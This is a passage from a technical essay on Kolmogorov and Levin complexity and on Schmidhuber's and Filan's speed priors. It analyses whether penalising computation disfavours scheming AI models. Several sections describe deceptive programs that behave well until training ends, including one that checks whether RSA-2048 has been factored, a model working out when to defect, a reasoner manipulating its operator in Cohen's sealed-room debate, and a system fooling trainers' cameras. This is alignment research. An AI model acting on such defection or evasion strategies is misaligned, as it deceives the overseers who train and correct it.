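Kt is computable, but the obvious method is slow. To decide whether Kt(x) is at most s, we can run Levin search through phase s, which takes up to about 2^(s+1) steps. For strings with no short, fast program, the number of steps is exponential in the length of the string.

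Eric Allender and co-authors gave strong evidence in 2006 that Kt has no polynomial-time algorithm. They showed that polynomial-size circuits that can look up which strings have high Kt could solve every problem solvable in exponential time. A fast algorithm for Kt would therefore let ordinary polynomial-size circuits solve all of those problems, which would be very surprising but wouldn't contradict any known theorem. Some of those problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, but this doesn't rule out one for Kt, because the reduction needs a different circuit for each input length and there may be no fast way to build those circuits.

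Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* that the question was still open in October 2026, but they prove that a variant of Kt takes exponential time to compute. In that variant, a program may guess, provided that every sequence of guesses leads either to the right string or to a report of failure.

### K^t and one-way functions

Anyone who has a short program for x can verify that K^t(x) is small by running the program for t steps and seeing whether it prints x. For polynomial t, deciding whether K^t(x) is small is therefore in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. Goldberg and colleagues note in their survey that nobody knows whether this problem is among the hardest in NP.

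The best evidence that K^t is hard to compute comes from cryptography. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert, and secure private-key encryption exists if and only if such functions do. Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is mildly hard on average. Mildly hard on average means that, for some fixed polynomial p, every efficient algorithm, including randomized ones, gets K^t wrong on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of the n-bit strings. The theorem holds for every polynomial time limit t(n) ≥ (1 + ε)n, where ε is any positive constant.

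To get a one-way function from the hardness of K^t, Liu and Pass define a function f that takes a number ℓ and a string of bits. It runs the first ℓ bits of the string as a program for t steps and outputs ℓ and whatever the program prints. Inverting f on the pair (ℓ, z) means finding an ℓ-bit program that prints z within t steps. Anyone who could do this for every ℓ could find the smallest one that works, which is K^t(z). So if K^t is hard to compute, f must be hard to invert.

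An inverter that succeeds on typical outputs of f might still fail on random strings, and the proof has to rule this out. Every n-bit string has a program that contains the string and is at most n + c bits long, where c is a constant, so f produces each string with probability at least 2^(−(n+c))/(n + c). A uniform draw produces each string with probability 2^(−n), which is higher by at most a factor of order n. An inverter that rarely fails on f's outputs therefore also rarely fails on random strings.

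The other direction uses pseudorandom generators, which exist if one-way functions do. They stretch a short random seed into a longer string that looks random to any efficient test. The generator and seed together form a short, fast program for that string, whereas a truly random string almost never has one. An algorithm that computed K^t for every string could therefore tell the two apart and break the generator. This isn't enough to show average-case hardness, because an algorithm could be right about nearly all strings and wrong about the rare ones the generator produces. Liu and Pass solve this with a generator whose outputs lose very little of the seed's randomness, so there are too many of them for the algorithm's errors to cover.

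Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. Such a proof, or an outright proof that K^t is hard, would imply that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems with easily checked answers have no polynomial-time algorithm. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a December 3, 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes P versus NP as still open and doesn't expect to live to see a proof by human or machine. One reader replied that AI might soon do centuries' worth of mathematics in months, which makes such confidence hard to justify.

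In October 2026 OpenAI used AI to refute a popular hardness assumption, the exponential-time hypothesis. It held that 3-SAT, a standard problem about satisfying logical formulas, requires 2^(cn) steps for n variables and some constant c > 0. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the exponent in the new running time as n log log n/√(log n), up to a constant factor. Results that depended on the hypothesis are no longer supported. Liu and Pass's theorem doesn't use it, and the new algorithm still takes more than polynomial time, so one-way functions may still exist.

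If they do, a learner with limited time can end up with only programs far longer than the shortest fast one. *The program is still there* (2026) constructs strings of N bits that each have a fast program of about √N bits, and shows that no polynomial-time algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding even a fast program of N/2 bits. For a million-bit string, those lengths are about 1,000 and 500,000 bits. If P = NP, on the other hand, a polynomial-time algorithm can determine the length of the shortest fast program and then build the program one bit at a time. The hard strings come from a pseudorandom generator, and ordinary training data need not resemble them. But the result does show that a hypothesis can rank highly under a prior and still be hard for a learner to find.

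## Schmidhuber's speed prior and its 2016 variant

Solomonoff's prior M can give a lot of weight to data that would take longer than the age of the universe to compute, as long as some short program eventually prints them. Schmidhuber thought such data should not count as simple. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, assumes that the data we observe are generated by a deterministic computation on a machine that presumably has limited resources, so data that take a lot of computation should be rare. His exact postulate is that the strings no method can compute within t steps should have a total prior probability at most inversely proportional to t.

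Schmidhuber's original prior, S_Fast, satisfies this postulate up to a constant factor. So does S_Kt, a variant that Filan and colleagues introduced in 2016 to penalise strings of high Levin complexity more directly.

### Building S_Fast from phases

Schmidhuber's technical report *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) derives an algorithm named FAST from Levin search by removing the test for a correct answer. FAST prints everything that any program can print. As in Levin search, phase i runs every program p of at most i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps.

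Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before, so Schmidhuber gives it half the probability:

S_Fast(x) = Σ over i of [ 2^(−i) × Σ 2^(−|p|) ]

The inner sum covers the programs that print x in phase i, and it approaches M(x) as i grows. Schmidhuber therefore compares using M to picking a phase at random, with probability zero for every phase that has a computable number. This would leave only phases that require infinite computation, and Schmidhuber argues that those are the ones that should get no probability.

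A procedure called GUESS draws strings from S_Fast with coin tosses:

1. Toss a coin until it lands heads, and let i be the number of tosses. The time limit is 2^i steps.
2. Run the universal machine. Whenever it asks for another bit of its program, toss the coin to supply the bit and halve the time limit.
3. Stop when the machine has used up its time.

Suppose a three-bit program prints x in 100 steps. Reading three bits divides the time limit by eight, so the program finishes only if i is at least 10, which leaves at least 128 steps. This requires the first nine tosses to be tails, which has probability 1/512. Later tosses must then match the program's three bits, which has probability 1/8, so the program contributes 1/4,096 to S_Fast(x). Every run of GUESS has a finite time limit, but the average limit is infinite, because each possible value of i adds 2^(−i) × 2^i = 1 to the average.

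### S_Kt and the factor of two

Filan and colleagues define their variant directly from program length and running time:

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x), summed over all p with p → x

Each term equals 2 to the power −(|p| + log₂ t(p, x)), and the sum in the exponent is the quantity that Levin complexity minimises. We might expect S_Fast to come to the same thing, since its phases are based on that quantity too. But Filan and colleagues proved that, up to a constant factor,

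S_Fast(x) = Σ 2^(−2|p|) / t(p, x)

The proof follows the contribution of a single program p:

- If p prints x in phase i, it also prints x in every later phase. Its contributions halve from each phase to the next, so they add up to twice the first one, or 2 × 2^(−i) × 2^(−|p|).
- The first phase in which p succeeds satisfies i − 1 < |p| + log₂ t ≤ i. So 2^(−i) is at most 2^(−|p|)/t and more than half of it.
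- The total contribution of p is therefore at least 2^(−2|p|)/t, and it cannot exceed twice that.

For the three-bit program, 2^(−6)/100 is 1/6,400, and the exact contribution of 1/4,096 is about 1.6 times as large.

The factor of two arises in GUESS because a longer program is less likely to come up in the coin tosses, and every bit it reads also halves the time it has left. S_Kt has a similar procedure without the halving. It draws a random time limit that is at least t with probability 1/t, feeds the machine coin tosses, and stops the machine when the limit is reached. The probability that the output begins with x is then exactly S_Kt(x). Length therefore counts twice as heavily in S_Fast as in S_Kt, so S_Fast puts less relative emphasis on speed, despite its name.

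### Two properties that make them speed priors

The first property is Schmidhuber's postulate, which for S_Kt means that the strings no program can compute within t steps have a total weight of at most 1/t. To avoid counting a string and its continuations separately, the proof considers only the shortest such strings, those whose beginnings can all be computed within t steps. Every program for one of these strings takes more than t steps, so it contributes less than 2^(−|p|)/t. These programs form a prefix-free set, so by Kraft's inequality the values of 2^(−|p|) add up to at most one, which gives the 1/t bound.

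This is a property of data, and a string counts as fast if at least one program prints it quickly. Programs A and S print the same training outputs, so the property can't distinguish between them.

The second property is about programs. Suppose some program q prints the first n bits of a sequence within f(n) steps, and let g(n) be a function that grows faster than f(n). As n increases, programs that need at least g(n) steps lose all influence compared with those that need at most f(n). Under S_Kt, the slow programs contribute at most 1/g(n) in total, again by Kraft's inequality, and q alone contributes at least 2^(−|q|)/f(n). The ratio is at most

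2^|q| × f(n)/g(n)

which tends to zero. Schmidhuber had already proved the same result for S_Fast. Filan and colleagues knew of no other priors with both properties.

Two limits on this result matter for scheming. If q has 1,000 bits and the slow programs take n times as long as q, the bound is 2^1000/n, which is useless until the sequence has more than 10^301 bits. The result also requires the slower program's running time to grow faster than the faster program's. S always takes 1.2 times as long as A, so its share of the mixture never shrinks. That share would eventually become negligible if S's extra work per answer kept growing, for example because it reread all its past inputs each time.

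S_Fast can count strongly against undiscovered structure. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) examines how likely further searching is to find a better compression of some data after progress has stalled. Under S_Fast the probability is close to zero, and the paper describes S_Fast as the most conservative of the three priors it compares.

### How well the speed priors predict

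For deterministic data, the argument that bounds M's mistakes works here too, because each mistake at least halves the weight of the sequence so far. If a program p prints the first n bits in t steps, that weight can't fall below 2^(−|p|)/t under S_Kt or 2^(−2|p|)/t under S_Fast. The number of mistakes is at most

|p| + log₂ t for S_Kt, and 2|p| + log₂ t for S_Fast

If t is a polynomial in n, both bounds grow only logarithmically. Take a 1,000-bit program that needs n² steps to print n bits. Over a million bits, M makes at most 1,000 mistakes, S_Kt at most 1,040 and S_Fast at most 2,040. The bounds for S_Kt and S_Fast rise by two mistakes each time the sequence doubles in length, while M's stays fixed. None of the three bounds limits when the mistakes happen.

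For random data, Filan and colleagues' theorem applies to any distribution μ that is estimable in polynomial time. This means that a polynomial-time program can compute the probability μ(x) to within a constant factor. The theorem compares a predictor using S_Kt with one that knows μ, where each prediction costs between 0 and 1. If the informed predictor's expected loss over n predictions is L, the S_Kt predictor's expected loss exceeds it by at most

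2D + 2√(L × D), where D is of order log n

L is at most n, so the excess is at most of order √(n log n). Leaving out constants, that is about 3,700 over a million predictions, or less than 0.4 percent of them. The constants depend on μ and could be large.

The main step in the proof is to show that S_Kt(x) is at least μ(x) divided by a polynomial in n. M satisfies a stronger bound, with a constant in place of the polynomial. To find a suitable program for x, Filan and colleagues build a machine that divides the line from 0 to 1 into stretches, one for each possible output, with widths given by the estimated probabilities. The machine reads its program as the binary digits of a point on the line, and prints each bit of output once the digits read so far determine which stretch the point is in. A likely string has a wide stretch, so a few digits are enough to place the point inside it. The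 shortest program for x is therefore a constant number of bits longer than −log₂ μ(x), and it runs in polynomial time.

Vladimir Vovk's 1989 method also predicts data from distributions that are easy to compute, but its user has to choose a polynomial time limit in advance, and it has no guarantee for distributions that need more time. S_Kt works for every polynomial at once, the same advantage Levin complexity has over a fixed cap on running time.

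### Random data under S_Fast

The same proof fails for S_Fast. Programs for random data are long because they have to contain the random choices, and S_Fast counts a program's length twice. The proof therefore shows only that S_Fast(x) is at least μ(x)² divided by a polynomial. For a million fair coin tosses, the extra factor of μ(x) adds a million bits to D. The bound on the loss then exceeds a million, which is useless because the total loss on a million predictions can't exceed a million.

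Schmidhuber's earlier guarantee for S_Fast covers only data drawn from a similar prior, such as the same prior on a different machine. Filan and colleagues suspected that S_Fast has no guarantee like S_Kt's for data from other distributions.

A rough calculation supports them. Suppose a coin lands heads two thirds of the time, so the true odds of heads are two to one. If S_Fast behaves roughly like μ(x)², its odds are about four to one, and it gives heads a probability of 80 percent instead of 67. This does no harm if the only aim is to guess the more likely side. But if wrongly predicting heads incurs a loss of 1 and wrongly predicting tails a loss of 1/3, predicting heads minimizes expected loss only when its probability is above 75 percent. The S_Fast predictor would choose heads every time and lose an extra 1/9 per toss on average, so its excess loss would grow in proportion to n. This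 isn't a proof, because it replaces the whole mixture with a single approximate term.

The question still seems to be open a decade later. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), extends the positive results, but for S_Kt. It considers an agent whose actions affect what it observes, in an environment estimable in polynomial time. If the agent looks only a limited distance ahead, the average gap between the value that S_Kt assigns to its policy and the true value tends to zero. The result covers only the policy the agent follows, so it doesn't guarantee accurate predictions about actions the agent never takes.

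Goldberg and colleagues take another route to efficient prediction of random sequences. They show that if a fast randomised algorithm could tell strings with short, fast programs from strings that have no short program at all, a learner could predict the output of any efficient random source. The learner's running time would be polynomial in the size of the source's description, the source's running time and the accuracy required. However, such a learner could also predict the output of pseudorandom generators, so it can't exist if one-way functions do.

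### How long the priors take to compute

Both priors are computable, unlike M. To approximate S_Fast(x), we can run the first k phases of FAST and add up their contributions. The remaining phases add at most 2^(−k) in total. If x has n bits, S_Fast(x) is at least about 2^(−2n), so a little over 2n phases are enough for a good approximation. The first k phases take 2^(k+1) × (k − 1) + 2 steps, so the total number of steps is exponential in n.

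The same method is much slower for S_Kt. After k phases it may have missed a huge number of programs that are longer than k bits but run quickly. Together these could contribute as much as 1/(k + 1), which shrinks far more slowly than 2^(−k). The number of phases must therefore be exponential in n, and the number of steps doubly exponential. For a ten-bit string, leaving out lower-order terms, S_Fast needs about 20 phases and 40 million steps, while S_Kt needs more than 1,000 phases and more than 10^300 steps. S_Fast is easier to compute because it penalizes length twice, which makes the contribution of long programs negligible.

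These are upper bounds, so faster algorithms might exist, but Filan and colleagues proved that neither prior has a polynomial-time one. Suppose a program could approximate S_Kt closely in polynomial time. We could then build a sequence in which each next bit is the one to which the approximation assigns the lower probability. This sequence is deterministic and computable in polynomial time, so a predictor using the approximation should make only logarithmically many mistakes on it. But the predictor gets every bit wrong, which is a contradiction. The same argument works for S_Fast. It needs no unproven assumption, whereas nobody has yet shown that Kt itself has no polynomial-time algorithm.

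If some program prints a sequence in polynomial time, S_Fast's predictions on that sequence also take only polynomial time to compute, while the best known method for S_Kt takes exponential time. The sequence built to defeat S_Fast is not one of these, because printing it requires computing S_Fast. Even for sequences that can be printed in polynomial time, the constant factor in S_Fast's computation time is at least 2^(2|p|), or about 10^602 for a 1,000-bit program p.

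To prove this, Filan and colleagues need a lower bound on the weight of each possible next bit, including the wrong one. They construct a program that runs p until it has printed n bits and then prints a chosen bit. Storing n takes about 2 log₂ n bits, or 40 bits for a million, and the instructions add a fixed number more. The crudest treacherous program, which behaves well only until a preset moment, needs the same extra bits. If we ignore the fixed part and the small amount of extra running time, adding this switch after a million bits divides the program's weight by about 2^40 under S_Kt and 2^80 under S_Fast. A scheming model doesn't need to store the moment, because it can work out when to defect.

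### Do hidden optimizers keep their weight?

The argument that M is malign relied on unlimited running time, which lets a program simulate a whole civilization without penalty. A speed prior penalizes the computation that simulation takes. In 2019, commenters on a post by Michael Cohen debated at length whether this penalty is enough. The post, originally titled "Asymptotically Benign AGI", is now called *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*.

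Cohen had proposed an agent that works in a sealed room with a human operator and learns which program best predicts its observations and rewards. Its prior, which differed from both S_Fast and S_Kt, combined a preference for short descriptions with an adjustable penalty on computation per episode (one session in the room). Cohen hoped the penalty would eliminate programs that do extra work, such as simulating the outside world to influence it.

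Wei Dai doubted this. Simulating the operator exactly from quantum physics seems to take exponential time on an ordinary computer, so a speed penalty would rule that program out. The winning program might instead contain an intelligent agent that invents efficient ways to predict the operator, earns trust by predicting well, and eventually produces an output that manipulates the operator.

Cohen replied that a simpler program must beat such a program, because whatever prediction method the agent invents is itself a program, and running it directly is faster than first simulating an agent that decides to run it. Dai answered that the direct program may be much longer. A fast approximation of a human being could take far more bits to write out than an agent with a reason to invent that approximation. Dai compared this to controlling a robot stranded on a distant planet so that it reaches another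 star. A list of solutions to every problem along the way would be very long, and the shortest program that succeeds is probably a general intelligence with the goal of getting there.

Christiano made the same point in terms of bits. Suppose the laws of physics take n bits to specify, and a fast approximation that predicts our world well takes N bits, where N is far larger than n. The prior gives the approximation very little weight because it is long. But a reasoner can start from the n bits, work out the physics and derive the approximation, and so use it without incurring the prior's penalty for its length.

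Cohen's best reply was that a program that does honest science could find the approximation just as well, and should be shorter than one that also plans to defect. Christiano agreed that the prior contains programs that do science in order to predict well, and that they need only a few bits more than n. But he was worried about exactly these programs, because they pursue goals. If reasoners dominate the mixture, the outcome depends on whether the goal of predicting accurately takes fewer bits to specify than other goals that would lead a reasoner to predict accurately for now. This is close to Hubinger's comparison between aligned and scheming models, and the speed penalty hardly affects it, because both reasoners do mostly the same computation.

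They also disagreed about how much slower a reasoner has to be. Cohen argued that general systems do any particular task less efficiently than specialised ones, since a reasoner must interpret the method it has invented instead of running it directly. Christiano thought a program could avoid this by letting the reasoner write code that runs at full speed. Dai pointed out that some programming languages don't allow this. Christiano agreed that it depends on the universal machine, but added that a reasoner could recover almost all the lost speed if its program already contained the innermost loop of the calculation, the part that runs most often. Christiano thought the computation needed for simulation probably rules out entire alien civilizations, but not simpler artificial scientists.

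For S_Fast and S_Kt, Dai and Christiano have the stronger case, because both priors penalise only the logarithm of running time. A reasoner that takes 10^30 times as long as the direct program is penalised by only about 100 bits under S_Kt, and being 50 bits shorter would make up for the extra time under S_Fast. The penalty also shrinks with more inputs if the reasoning happens only once. Suppose a reasoner thinks for 10^12 steps, stores its conclusions, and then takes a million steps per input, just like the direct program. After a million inputs, its total running time is twice as long as the direct program's, and the penalty is one bit. After a billion inputs, it is only 0.1 percent longer, and the penalty is about a thousandth of a bit. If the reasoner finds a method whose running time grows more slowly than that of an honest simulation, the second property of speed priors even favours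 the reasoner, and the honest simulation drops out.

Christiano thought that a speed penalty clearly works only in the limit where running time is almost all that matters, because it then rules out reasoning altogether. How severe the penalty must be depends on how hard the physics is to compute. Dai thought the penalty would be hard to set in practice. If it is too harsh, the top-ranked program just outputs random bits, and if it is too mild, a dangerous reasoner can rank first. Cohen suggested starting with a harsh penalty and relaxing it gradually, but Dai replied that we would need to know where the safe range ends before reaching it.

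Cohen's theorem is about the long run. Christiano noted that it allows a malign program to cause trouble any finite number of times, because the program loses weight only when its predictions fail. Dai objected that a single such episode could be a disaster. Cohen gave Dai the largest prize for useful comments, $120, for the point about the short descriptions of simulated aliens. Before the work was published in 2020, Cohen replaced the prior with a very different one, and the safety argument now rests on an assumption about how much memory programs need.

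## How many bits a slower program can save

S_Kt and S_Fast penalise slow programs only through the logarithm of their running time, so a program can make up for being very slow by being slightly shorter. The exchange rate between length and running time measures this tradeoff. Any speed penalty on Turing machines needs such a rate because, as Hubinger points out in *Musings on the Speed Prior*, running time alone can't define a prior. Any machine can be padded with unused rules, so infinitely many Turing machines finish a given task within a thousand steps, and giving them all the same weight would make the weights add up to infinity. Penalising length as well keeps the sum finite, and a shorter program can then offset a longer running time.

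### The price of one bit

It follows from the definitions that saving one bit offsets a doubling of the running time under Kt and S_Kt, and a fourfold increase under S_Fast, where length counts twice. A prior could also penalize each step by c bits, in which case saving one bit would offset 1/c extra steps, however long the program already runs.

Program A takes 1,000,000 steps on an input and program S takes 1,200,000, but S is 40 bits shorter. If the penalty is the base-2 logarithm of running time, the slowdown adds log₂ 1.2, or about 0.26 bits, to S's penalty.

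| Measure | Total charge | One bit makes up for | S's lead over A | Point at which they tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | length | any slowdown | 40 bits | none |
| Kt and S_Kt | length + log₂ time | a doubling of time | 39.7 bits | S is 2^40 times as slow |
| S_Fast | 2 × length + log₂ time | a fourfold increase | 79.7 bits | S is 2^80 times as slow |
| Linear charge | length + c × time | 1/c steps | 40 − 200,000c bits | S takes 40/c extra steps |

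On a computer that executes a billion steps per second, A answers in a thousandth of a second. S could take almost 35 years per answer before Kt ranked it below A, and more than two thousand times the age of the universe before S_Fast did.

If scheming adds 0.1 percent to the computation, as in Carlsmith's estimate, it raises S's Kt by about 0.0014 bits. Program lengths are whole numbers of bits, so making S a single bit shorter more than offsets this.

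Under a linear penalty of c bits per step, A ranks above S once c exceeds 0.0002, because S's 200,000 extra steps then add more than 40 bits. That rate is about 140 times what Kt adds for one more step at A's running time. If S took only 1,000 extra steps, c would have to exceed 0.04. At that rate, the penalty for A's own million steps is 40,000 bits, so a program that did the task in half the time could be almost 20,000 bits longer than A and still rank above it. A penalty that steep pushes a learner towards long programs that compute very little, such as lookup tables.

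### One charge for the whole run, or one for each input

The size of the penalty over many training inputs depends on how the prior combines their running times. Kt, S_Kt and S_Fast are defined using the total time to print the whole output. Over N inputs, A takes N million steps and S takes 1.2N million. The ratio is 1.2 for every N, so the penalty is still 0.26 bits after a billion inputs.

Suppose instead that the prior adds up the logarithms of the running times on each input. S then loses another 0.26 bits of its lead with every input, which multiplies the odds in favour of A by 1.2. S has lost 39.98 bits after 152 inputs and 40.24 after 153, at which point A moves ahead. If length counted twice, as it does in S_Fast, A would need 305 inputs. If length counted once but scheming added only 0.1 percent to the running time, A would need about 27,700.

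A linear penalty doesn't have this ambiguity, because steps add up across inputs. The threshold is 0.0002 bits per step for a single input and 0.0000000002 bits per step for a million inputs.

Adding up the logarithms gives A a large penalty too. Its running time adds about 20 bits per input, or more than 3,000 bits over 153 inputs. A program that ran a hundred times as fast would save 6.6 bits per input, so the rule that ranks A above S would also rank that program above A, even if it were 1,000 bits longer.

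### Three sketches of a program

An anonymous post from April 2022, *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, weighs program length against running time by sketching three programs in a few lines of code each. All three contain the same planner and the same knowledge of the world, including that a world exists outside training.

- The honest program stores the intended goal, or a good proxy for it, and plans how to achieve it.
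- The simple deceptive program stores the simplest possible goal. On every run it works out that it can pursue this goal better in the outside world, that it must do well in training to get there, and what the training task rewards. Then it does the task.
- The fast deceptive program stores both goals and a test for whether training is over. It could check, for example, whether anyone has factored RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge.

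Leaving out what they have in common, the programs compare as follows.

| Program | Extra length | Extra time on each run |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | intended goal | looking up the intended goal |
| Simple deceptive | simplest goal, code that links the task to the outside world | making that link, planning for the outside world, working out the intended goal |
| Fast deceptive | intended goal, simplest goal, test for the end of training | running the test, looking up the intended goal |

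The fast deceptive program is both longer and slower than the honest one, so it gets less weight however the prior trades length against speed. The post describes both differences as slight, but even a slight difference in length matters a lot under M, where 20 extra bits divide a program's weight by about a million. According to the post, training could still produce this kind of deception through the path it happens to take, but not because the prior favours it.

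The simple deceptive program corresponds to S. It beats the honest program only if leaving out the intended goal saves more than working the goal out again adds. The post prints this inequality backwards, but the intended direction is clear from its argument.

One commenter doubted that working out the goal takes much extra time, since any capable planner has to understand the task anyway. The author replied that an honest program could use the same shortcut by storing the instruction to find out what the environment rewards and do it, without first wanting something else. The commenter answered that "I want X" is shorter than that instruction even in English. They eventually agreed that a program that tests for the end of training must be slower or more complex than an honest program without such a test.

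Another commenter questioned the premise that the planner and its goal are separate parts. Nobody knows how to train a planner that can take any goal. The author thought the argument would be stronger without the separation, because a goal made up of many heuristics takes more space, and a deceptive program would need a second set. But without a separate planner, the deceptive program also can't be made shorter just by replacing a complicated goal with a simple one, so there is less reason to expect such a program even before considering speed.

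The same commenter described a system that learns to guard diamonds, discovers that its trainers judge it through cameras, and fools the cameras. The author agreed that the argument doesn't cover this system, because the system has no second goal to hide. It pursues a faulty version of the intended goal, and it doesn't need the extra reasoning about the outside world that a speed penalty could discourage.

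### Storing a fact or working it out again

The post's case against the simple deceptive program rests on the general claim that, at most reasonable exchange rates between program length and running time, storing a useful fact carries a smaller penalty than rediscovering it. The intuition is that a search has to consider several wrong candidates before it finds the right one. For example, a chess program that searches blindly examines a huge number of moves. If it also stores knowledge of which moves tend to be promising, it examines far fewer but takes up more space.

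We can test this claim against the exchange rates. Suppose a fact takes b bits to store. A blind search may have to try 2^b candidates, and if each test takes v steps while the rest of the program takes T, the search multiplies the running time by up to

1 + 2^b × v / T

Storing the fact adds b bits to a program's Kt, and searching for it adds the logarithm of this expression. If a test takes as long as the rest of the program, the two amounts are almost equal. If a test is quicker, searching adds less. With a 20-bit fact, ten steps per test and a million steps for everything else, the search makes the program about 11.5 times as slow, which adds 3.5 bits instead of 20. The advantage of searching is larger under S_Fast, because storing the fact adds 40 bits there. The calculation leaves out the code for the search and the test because the post assumes that every program contains a planner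 anyway.

The claim does hold under a linear penalty if the fact is long enough. At 0.0002 bits per step, the same search adds about 2,100 bits, while storing the fact still adds 20. In this example, storing a fact adds fewer bits than rediscovering it only when the fact is longer than 12 bits.

So the post's conclusion depends on a penalty that grows much faster than the logarithm of total time. A scheming model can also get the intended goal from its world model instead of blindly trying candidates, so it rediscovers the goal in less time than these figures suggest.

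The post proposes capping the model's thinking time for each action during training. Trainers would start with a very low cap and raise it in small increments until the model performs well, which should allow the honest program before the simple deceptive one. The increments can't be larger than the gap between the two programs' running times, which may be only 1,000 steps.

### When the model can remember its conclusions

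Hubinger discussed the post's ideas at length and reviewed a draft, but had already objected to this kind of argument in *Musings on the Speed Prior*. Once a prior penalizes length, Hubinger argues, it is very hard to know whether the honest model's extra speed saves enough time for each extra bit. We can work this out in the running example, where A's 40 extra bits save 200,000 steps, or 5,000 steps per bit. Under Kt, an extra bit is offset only if it halves the running time, which for S would mean saving 600,000 steps, 120 times what A saves per bit.

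Another objection is that a deceptive model might be able to store what it has worked out about the intended goal and look it up on later runs instead of deriving it again. Suppose S spends its 200,000 extra steps only on the first input and needs 100 extra steps to look up the answer on each later input. Even if the prior adds up the logarithms for each input, A now needs about 275,000 inputs to overtake S instead of 153. If the prior takes the logarithm of total time, the penalty shrinks towards 0.00014 bits as the number of inputs grows.

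*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* accepts that memory carried from one training episode to the next could remove almost all of the speed penalty, and recommends avoiding such memory. Hubinger still thinks that more emphasis on speed would probably make models safer, but worries that it would also make them less capable.

### Carlsmith's comparison of costs

Carlsmith divides the extra computation into deciding to do well in training, checking whether it is time to defect and, optionally, undermining the trainers before then, for example by inserting security holes into code. S doesn't undermine the trainers during training, because its outputs match A's.

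A model could store the decision, but it has to repeat the check as circumstances change. Carlsmith compares the check to planning a crime in a surveillance state where the police keep staging opportunities to catch people. If the model checks too little, it may act on a staged opportunity or miss a real one, but checking too much leaves less computation for its task.

Trainers can therefore make scheming take more computation by setting better traps, but this has little effect on the ranking under Kt. If better traps made S do a hundred times as much extra computation, it would take 21,000,000 steps on each input instead of 1,200,000. The penalty would rise from 0.26 to 4.4 bits, still far below 40.

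Storing the decision could cause the scheming model to lose its goal, a risk that a length calculation leaves out. Carlsmith suggests that once the stored conclusion "do well in training" drives good behaviour, training might fix that conclusion in place and remove the goal that led to it, so that the model would no longer be a scheming one.

Carlsmith guesses that scheming's disadvantage in speed outweighs its advantage in simplicity, because scheming might use 0.1 percent of a model's computation, while a simpler goal might save at most 0.0001 percent of its parameters. The first share is at least a thousand times the second.

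This comparison also has an exchange rate, with one percent of the computation worth about one percent of the parameters. If we apply that rate to A and S, using bits in place of parameters, S has to be more than 20 percent shorter to win because it takes 20 percent more time. Its saving of 40 bits is enough only if A is under 200 bits long. If scheming adds just 0.1 percent to the running time, S wins as long as A is under 40,000 bits, or about five kilobytes. A program capable of strategic planning is almost certainly too long for S to win in either case.

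Kt gives the opposite answer for the same two programs. Carlsmith and the defenders of the simplicity argument could agree on every estimate of length and time and still disagree about which program training favours. Carlsmith's rate makes sense if length and time matter because they use up capacity that could otherwise improve performance, but Kt's rate makes sense only if training rewards shortness far more steeply. Carlsmith adds that the calculation may not apply to networks that have memory, feed their outputs back in, or do the strategic reasoning in parallel with useful work.

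### Running time depends on the machine

The 20 percent difference between A and S assumes a particular universal machine. Switching to another changes program lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, but its effect on running time can grow with the running time. Filan and colleagues assume only that their universal machine can simulate any other with a polynomial slowdown, so a program that takes t steps on another machine might take t² on theirs.

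Even adding a tape can change how many steps a machine needs. To recognise strings made of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s, a two-tape machine can copy the 0s onto its second tape and then cross one off for each 1 it reads, so the number of steps is proportional to the string's length n.

With one tape, going back and forth to match the symbols one by one would take on the order of n² steps. A better method works in rounds:

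1. Check whether the total number of remaining symbols is even, and reject the string if it is odd.
2. Cross off every other 0 and every other 1.
3. Repeat until no 0s or no 1s remain, and accept only if both have run out.

With thirteen 0s, the rounds start with 13, 6, 3 and 1 of them, which are odd, even, odd and odd. Writing 1 for odd and 0 for even gives 1011, which is 13 in binary read backwards. If the total number of 0s and 1s is even, the two counts are both even or both odd. If this holds in every round, the original counts have the same binary digits, so they are equal. Each round halves the counts, so the method needs about log₂ n rounds and on the order of n log n steps.

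No one-tape machine can do substantially better. *Theory of One Tape Linear Time Turing Machines* credits Kobayashi with proving that one-tape machines whose running time grows more slowly than n log n can recognise only regular languages, which need only a fixed amount of memory. Comparing two counts that have no upper limit needs more. For a string of a million symbols, the second tape makes the task about 20 times as fast, ignoring constant factors, which reduces the time term in Kt by 4.3 bits.

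The gap is larger for palindromes, strings that read the same in both directions. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, note that recognising them takes on the order of n² steps with one tape but only n with two. A one-tape machine has to carry information from one half of the string to the other, and its internal state can hold only a fixed amount on each trip. *Constructive Separations and Their Consequences* (2022) describes a result by Maass that a one-tape machine still needs about n² steps even if it is allowed to guess. More tapes can't widen the gap, because a one-tape machine can imitate a machine with any fixed number of tapes in about the square of that machine's running time.

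In the running example, squaring one program's running time would outweigh the original 0.26-bit penalty. If a change of machine squared S's running time but left A's alone, S's lead under Kt would fall to about 20 bits. If it squared only A's, the lead would grow to about 60 bits. S wins in both cases, even though no one has established that it is only slightly slower than A. Under a linear penalty of 0.0002 bits per step, an extra 10^12 steps would add 200 million bits, so the choice of machine alone could decide which program wins.

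Constant factors are even easier to change. Zwirn and Delahaye cite the linear speed-up theorem, which lets us replace a Turing machine with one that does the same job in any chosen fraction of the time, plus the time to read the input. The new machine uses a larger alphabet in which one symbol stands for several old ones, so each of its steps can replace many of the old machine's. Hutter calls this "cheating somewhat" in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* and rules it out by timing every program on the same universal machine.

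Fixing the machine makes 20 percent a definite quantity, but a linear penalty still depends on how much the machine does in one step. If a new machine did the work of ten old steps in one, S would take 20,000 extra steps instead of 200,000, and c would have to exceed 0.002 for A to win. The factor of ten cancels out under a logarithmic penalty.

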